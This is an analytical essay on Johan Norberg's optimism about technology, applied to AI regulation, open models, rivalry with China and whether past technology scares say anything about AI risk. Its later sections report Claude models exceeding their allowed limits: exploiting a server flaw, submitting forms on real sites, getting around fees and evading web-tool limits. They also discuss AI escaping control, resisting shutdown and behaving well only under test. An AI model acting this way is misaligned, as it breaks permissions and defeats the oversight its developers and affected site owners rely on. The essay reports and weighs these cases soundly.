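Defenders of the Act reply that its critics blame the wrong thing. Uuk and Tamkivi (2025), in *The European Union has a bureaucracy problem that holds back startups*, call the campaign against the AI rules a "red herring" by big technology companies. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, but Tamkivi is a venture investor and former Skype executive with an obvious interest in European startups doing well. TeachPrivacy calls it magical thinking to expect AI to spring up once Europe cuts its rules. Norberg's own example supports the defenders, because Europe was already trying and failing to catch up with Google in 2005, 19 years before the AI Act became law.

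Magnus Brunner, a European commissioner, told Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026) that Europe's rules do not stifle innovation. Part of the European pitch to investors is that the rules are stable and the same in every member state, so a company need not deal with 27 different laws. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union's AI Regulation* (2026), the European approach also aims to restrain large technology companies and strengthen users and smaller firms, the opposite of what Norberg expects regulation to do. Eguiluz, Brando and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, question whether a product that routinely violates people's rights should be called an innovation. Two of the four authors work for the online classifieds company Adevinta or a subsidiary, so the argument comes partly from people who have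 to comply with the rules.

Neither side can yet measure the effects of the most demanding duties, because those duties do not start until December 2027. Larouche and Yu (2025), in *Between Permission and Protection*, find that legal scholars also lack a sound general account of how law affects innovation, and have only a protective and a permissive tradition that developed in practice. Norberg's argument gives good reasons to look for damage among small firms and abandoned products, but it does not show how large that damage is or how it compares with the harm the rules prevent.

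### Open models and rivalry with China

Norberg has not set out a position on open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download, run and modify, but the argument of *Open* points towards supporting it. If progress comes from many people combining ideas in unplanned ways, a downloadable model lets far more of them try than one kept on a company's servers. In his preface, Norberg says his defence of capitalism does not rest on capitalists behaving well, since "they often do not behave well unless they have to". A free alternative is one of the things that can force them to, which is another reason to support open models.

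That need not mean a law requiring companies to publish their models, which would fit poorly with his defence of private property. He also doesn't seem to think dominant companies need much help to fall. The second part of the IEA's *Book review* lists Nokia, Kodak, Yahoo and Myspace among firms that once looked unassailable, and says that only about one in ten of the biggest American companies was already big in the 1950s. He would have a clearer complaint about rules that burden people who build on others' work. Under the AI Act, as Mills explains, a business that substantially modifies another's system, or puts it to a high-risk use, can take on the duties of the original provider. That gives users a responsible party, but it also makes the tinkering Norberg values more expensive.

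Carliner reports Norberg's view that private entrepreneurs, with relatively little interference from officials, built the technologies in which China leads, and that Americans who want to copy Chinese industrial policy have therefore misunderstood why China succeeded. Lind strongly disagrees, pointing out that China had 48 percent of world shipbuilding output in 2022, with the help of subsidies, and that DJI, a state-funded company, controls more than half of the civilian drone market. Lind adds that American computing grew out of military contracts when private demand would not have paid for it. Norberg accepts that the government funded the early internet but calls the result a happy side effect. He also concedes that poor countries have sometimes used industrial policy to catch up with known technology. In a note to *El manifiesto capitalista*, he admits that Taiwan and South Korea did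 so, though for a shorter time and less extensively than others.

Norberg therefore has a fairly strong case against governments choosing AI champions at the technological frontier, where nobody knows which method will win. His case against techno-nationalism, which treats technology as a national possession to guard from rivals, has more exceptions. He thinks an isolated China would be more dangerous than one that trades. His evidence is that fear of Western sanctions has kept China from arming Russia in Ukraine. But he accepts limits on trade in certain items for security reasons, and the IEA's reviewer says that he would not hand sensitive work to a company controlled by the Chinese Communist Party.

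Advanced chips could easily fall under that exception. A Chinese model that Europeans download and run on their own computers is harder to classify. They would not depend on a Chinese company to keep it running, and they could study and change it, much as the societies in Norberg's golden ages borrowed from rivals. But they would also rely on a system trained under the censorship he criticises. Norberg's principles are a reason to let people use it for most purposes, but they do not settle whether a ministry or a power company should use it.

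## Whether earlier technology scares are a guide to AI

Norberg's arguments about jobs and regulation both assume that AI will turn out roughly like the technologies before it. ITIF, an American technology policy think tank that is also optimistic about AI, concedes in *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025) that if AI really were unlike any earlier technology, two centuries of advances without widespread job losses or social instability would be "much less reassuring". It then argues that AI is not so unusual.

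### The case that AI is different

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, has argued the opposite view for more than a decade. In November 2026 the Norwegian newspaper *Morgenbladet* ran a six-page profile of him under a headline accusing AI companies of playing Russian roulette with humanity (Häggström 2026, *Porträtterad i Morgenbladet*).

Häggström's argument in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) has three steps. First, machines could become vastly better than people at the kinds of thinking needed to take over the world. He argues that evolution is unlikely to have reached the highest possible intelligence, and that thinking is information processing, which does not need a biological brain. Second, engineers could build such machines fairly soon, a claim he regards as much more open to debate. Third, unless engineers give the machines the right goals, they may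 put other goals ahead of human welfare. He bases this partly on misbehaviour by existing models and partly on the theory that almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence, so that a machine could understand human values thoroughly without sharing them.

As with Bostrom's claim about machines that resist being switched off, the old scares can't show which of these steps, if any, is wrong.

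The people warning about AI also fit Norberg's theory badly. He expects people to resist inventions that threaten their position. Filippo de Strata, a monk who complained to the Doge of Venice about the printing press in the 1470s, fits the theory, since his monastery earned money from copying manuscripts. But in *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* (2026), Häggström cites Alan Turing and Geoffrey Hinton, neither of whom was protecting an old trade from AI. Turing, a founder of modern computer science, wrote in 1951 that machines should at some stage be expected to take control. Hinton told guests at the 2024 Nobel banquet that the technology behind his own prize could end in catastrophe.

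AI companies have a commercial motive for describing their products as frighteningly powerful. When Anthropic warned in June 2026 about AI that improves itself, the Swedish columnist Björn Jeffrey called the warning "today's cry wolf". In *The overlooked divide in the AI debate*, Häggström replies that nobody needs to determine Anthropic's motives, because many independent researchers share the concern.

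A Canadian member of Parliament asked Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, about people who had worried about earlier technologies. In the testimony published by openparliament.ca, Bourgon granted that many of them had been wrong, but said that some had been right, for instance about nuclear weapons. He also argued that AI is "different in kind" because a loom automates one physical task, whereas a machine that can think roughly as people do could automate the work of automating things.

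The law professor Matthew Tokson is more concerned with what governments should do while nobody knows the odds. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), he proposes splitting the extinction scenario into parts that do have precedents, estimating the probability of each, and multiplying the estimates. To use invented numbers, a 50 percent chance that someone builds superintelligence, a 40 percent chance that its goals then conflict with human ones, and a 20 percent chance that the conflict ends in extinction give a 4 percent chance overall. For the middle step, Tokson cites a system that was trained to sort data quickly and learned to delete it all because that was quickest. The method makes it easier to see where people disagree, though each number is still a guess.

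None of the three was answering Norberg. Tokson was replying to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and Häggström appears never to have written about Norberg. But one of Häggström's complaints applies to Norberg's 2018 video. In *What Max Tegmark really said about AI risk* (2024), he criticises the Swedish commentator Mathias Sundin for reporting that Tegmark had promised "certain doom" when Tegmark had said "probably". The video's summary similarly dropped the word "potentially" from what Musk had said.

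### What a record of false alarms proves

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If an event has occurred s times in n trials, his rule of succession puts the chance that it will occur in the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2). The rule assumes that the trials are alike and that every possible frequency was equally likely at the start. As an illustration, if there had been 30 technology scares and no catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe with the next one would be (0 + 1)/(30 + 2), or about 3 percent. After 300 scares without catastrophe, it would still be about 0.3 percent.

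Norberg's supporters could fairly object that, before the first scare, the rule puts the chance of catastrophe at one half, which hardly anyone would believe about a new invention. Someone who started from 1 percent, and was as confident in that figure as if they had already seen 100 cases, would end up at 1/130, or about 0.8 percent.

Even that may be too high when the stake is everyone's life. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to save a family five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, with a 1 percent chance of killing them all. Nobody sane would agree. AI's benefits are far larger than five minutes saved, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström cites, would accept a 2 percent risk of extinction because AI might save people from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. At 2 percent per release, humanity would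 more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. He puts the present risk well above 10 percent, but this is his judgement, not a figure calculated from past cases. A person could accept Norberg's whole record of past scares, estimate the risk of extinction at 3 percent and still want AI companies to slow down.

The record has another weakness when the feared event is extinction, because nobody would survive to record it. If 1,000 inhabited planets each invented 30 technologies, and each technology had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone on its planet, about 42 planets would survive. Their historians would all find 30 alarms and no extinction, just as they would if every technology had been harmless.

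A reasonable reply is that technologies that dangerous should also cause disasters short of extinction, which would leave witnesses. If earlier inventions had often come close to ending humanity, historians would know of more near misses. But they might misread some of the cases they have. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Three of them looked into it and thought it very unlikely, but wrote that further work was "highly desirable". Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, so the case looks like a false alarm, but the people in charge went ahead with the test without knowing that.

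All these calculations also depend on the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how a new one will turn out. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) compares AI to nuclear technology in its irreversible worldwide effects, to the Industrial Revolution in its effect on work, and to earlier computing in how it developed. Tokson suggests another reference class, encounters between more capable and less capable species. Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate. Someone who compares AI to computers will therefore be far less afraid than someone who compares it to an invasive species. The comparison with species is only appropriate if AI can pursue aims of its own, so history can't settle the matter until people know whether it can.

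A fair list of past alarms should include at least two that proved right. Posner (2026), in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, recalls that Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, urging him to develop nuclear weapons before Germany did. Six years later American planes dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. The physicists were right that such a bomb was possible, though Germany never built one. This is an awkward precedent for people who want a pause in AI, because the warning started a race. But as Matthew Yglesias writes in Slow Boring, activists in the 1970s drastically overstated the dangers of nuclear power stations. Nuclear technology therefore counts for or against Norberg depending on which of the two alarms one puts on the list.

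The other warning came from English textile workers. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* describes the Luddites of the 1810s as mostly skilled men who had served seven-year apprenticeships and feared for their livelihoods. Their fear was justified, since for about three decades before the 1840s, productivity and profits rose while wages and living standards did not. Norberg, however, told Human Progress that the historian Emma Griffin had read the diaries and autobiographies of people who lived through industrialisation and found that they came to see it as a golden age. He said only poets and philosophers complained consistently. Both accounts can be true, because the Luddites never numbered more than a few thousand in an industry that employed as many as a million, and people who came to the factories from worse places had more reason to be pleased.

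If these two warnings are added to the 30 false ones, Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next warning proves substantially right at (2 + 1)/(32 + 2), or about 9 percent. That covers much more than extinction. Yglesias, criticizing the investor Marc Andreessen, uses the name "the Techno-Optimist's Fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that each technology is good because technology has been good on the whole. The criticism applies less to Norberg because he expects most experiments to fail, and his case depends more on what happens after a failure.

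### Whether people could correct the mistake

Norberg reassures readers that knowledge now sits in many places, so others could carry on if the leading nations failed. This argument is strong if societies fail for separate reasons. If 50 societies each had an independent 10 percent risk of collapse, the chance of all 50 collapsing would be practically zero. But if one cause had a 10 percent chance of destroying them all together, having 50 of them would not help. An AI that escaped its makers' control could be such a cause, since it could copy itself to computers in other countries.

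Having many independent developers could even increase this particular danger. In ordinary innovation, it helps if more people try, because one success in a hundred is enough. But if a machine could escape everybody's control, a single failure would be enough to cause the harm, so each additional developer adds to the risk.

Tokson concludes that when a technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe that nobody can measure, governments should follow a "maximin" rule and choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. But forgoing AI could also end in disaster, such as a pandemic that AI could have stopped, and the rule gives no clear answer if both policies could lead to one. Tokson allows that regulation might be wrong if its likely costs exceeded the likely harm from the technology.

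Häggström goes further and wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence as soon as possible, by international agreement if necessary. He argues against waiting until the last safe moment, since nobody can identify it and people will therefore stop either too early or too late. He would much rather they stopped too early.

Norberg's history suggests a good reply, though he has not made this argument about AI himself. Stopping everyone takes an authority that nobody can escape. The Ming emperors had that authority within China, and their ban on exploration outlasted the fears that produced it by centuries. Columbus could at least try another king. Under a worldwide ban on advanced AI, a researcher with a safe method would have nowhere else to go, and officials might keep finding reasons to extend the ban. Still, people could correct even a mistake as terrible as the Ming ban, but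 they could not recover from extinction. In Norberg's telling, China began to recover from five centuries of stagnation in the late 1970s, when Deng Xiaoping permitted what some farmers were already doing.

### Tool or agent

Most people who are optimistic about AI do not think it will cause human extinction. Yglesias argues that they are sceptics about superintelligence, and that they repeat the arguments they would make about social media or mobile phones. Norberg, in his 2018 video, belongs to this group. The American writer Michael Lind, usually a critic of free-market economics, is on the same side, judging by the title of Lind (2026), *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*. Margaryan (2025), *AI is not an agent*, disputes the historian Yuval Harari's claim that AI can make decisions and take power away from people, and insists that AI is a tool.

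Narayanan and Kapoor provide the best version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish inventing better AI methods from developing products and from people adopting those products, and they expect large economic and social effects to take decades. They expect people to keep control of AI, and more and more human work to consist of controlling it. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They recommend resilience against catastrophic risks and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal.

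This would give Norberg a reason to class AI with electricity rather than with the atomic bomb, which his own list of scares can't do. But Narayanan and Kapoor present their forecast as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. Someone could agree that slow, controllable AI is the most likely future and still worry about a 5 percent chance of something else. Narayanan and Kapoor appear not to have revised the essay since April 2025, and newer evidence bears on it.

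Some of that evidence concerns speed. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measured the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. It was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 it reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and it is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. This supports Häggström's argument, particularly the step he thought most debatable.

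Some results from the same tests supported the sceptics. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, so he seems to hold to his view. The weakness is real, but it was found in the public models of one autumn, and the other scores are rising tenfold a year.

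METR also studied whether AI is speeding up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Faster research does not contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that adoption is slow. But slow adoption limits only the dangers that arise when customers use a model, and a model can cause trouble before its maker has sold it to anyone.

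Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee requirement to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than earlier incidents, in three of which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blames those earlier incidents partly on poor security, since a misconfigured test had left the models connected to the internet, and partly on the models' "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of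 a narrow task".

That phrase describes something closer to Bostrom's argument than to the robots in Norberg's video. The models treated a restriction as an obstacle to finishing a job, and did not treat people as rivals. This makes it hard to keep calling AI simply a tool, because tools do not look for ways around their users. But the incidents were small, and they happened under test conditions or inside the company that built the model. They show that AI can act against its makers' wishes, but not whether it could do so on a scale that nobody could stop.

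The biology trial of February 2026 supports Norberg's side on a different danger, people misusing AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues gave some of 153 novices in a real laboratory access to AI models and the rest none. Access made no significant difference to completing a core set of tasks. This is good evidence against the idea that a chatbot could already turn any amateur into a maker of biological weapons. But the trial tested models from mid-2025, and it could not have shown whether a model would act on its own.

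Norberg's supporters can cite the Claude incidents as their best evidence. Anthropic noticed the faults, published them and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, all before anyone suffered serious harm. This is the trial and error that Norberg trusts, and a ban on building the models would have prevented anyone from learning about the faults. But trial and error only works if people can see the errors. Häggström points out that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and that a sufficiently capable model might behave well only while someone is testing it. Bicycles and forks could not change their behaviour during a test, so we cannot judge from Norberg's record of scares how well people would cope with a machine that did.
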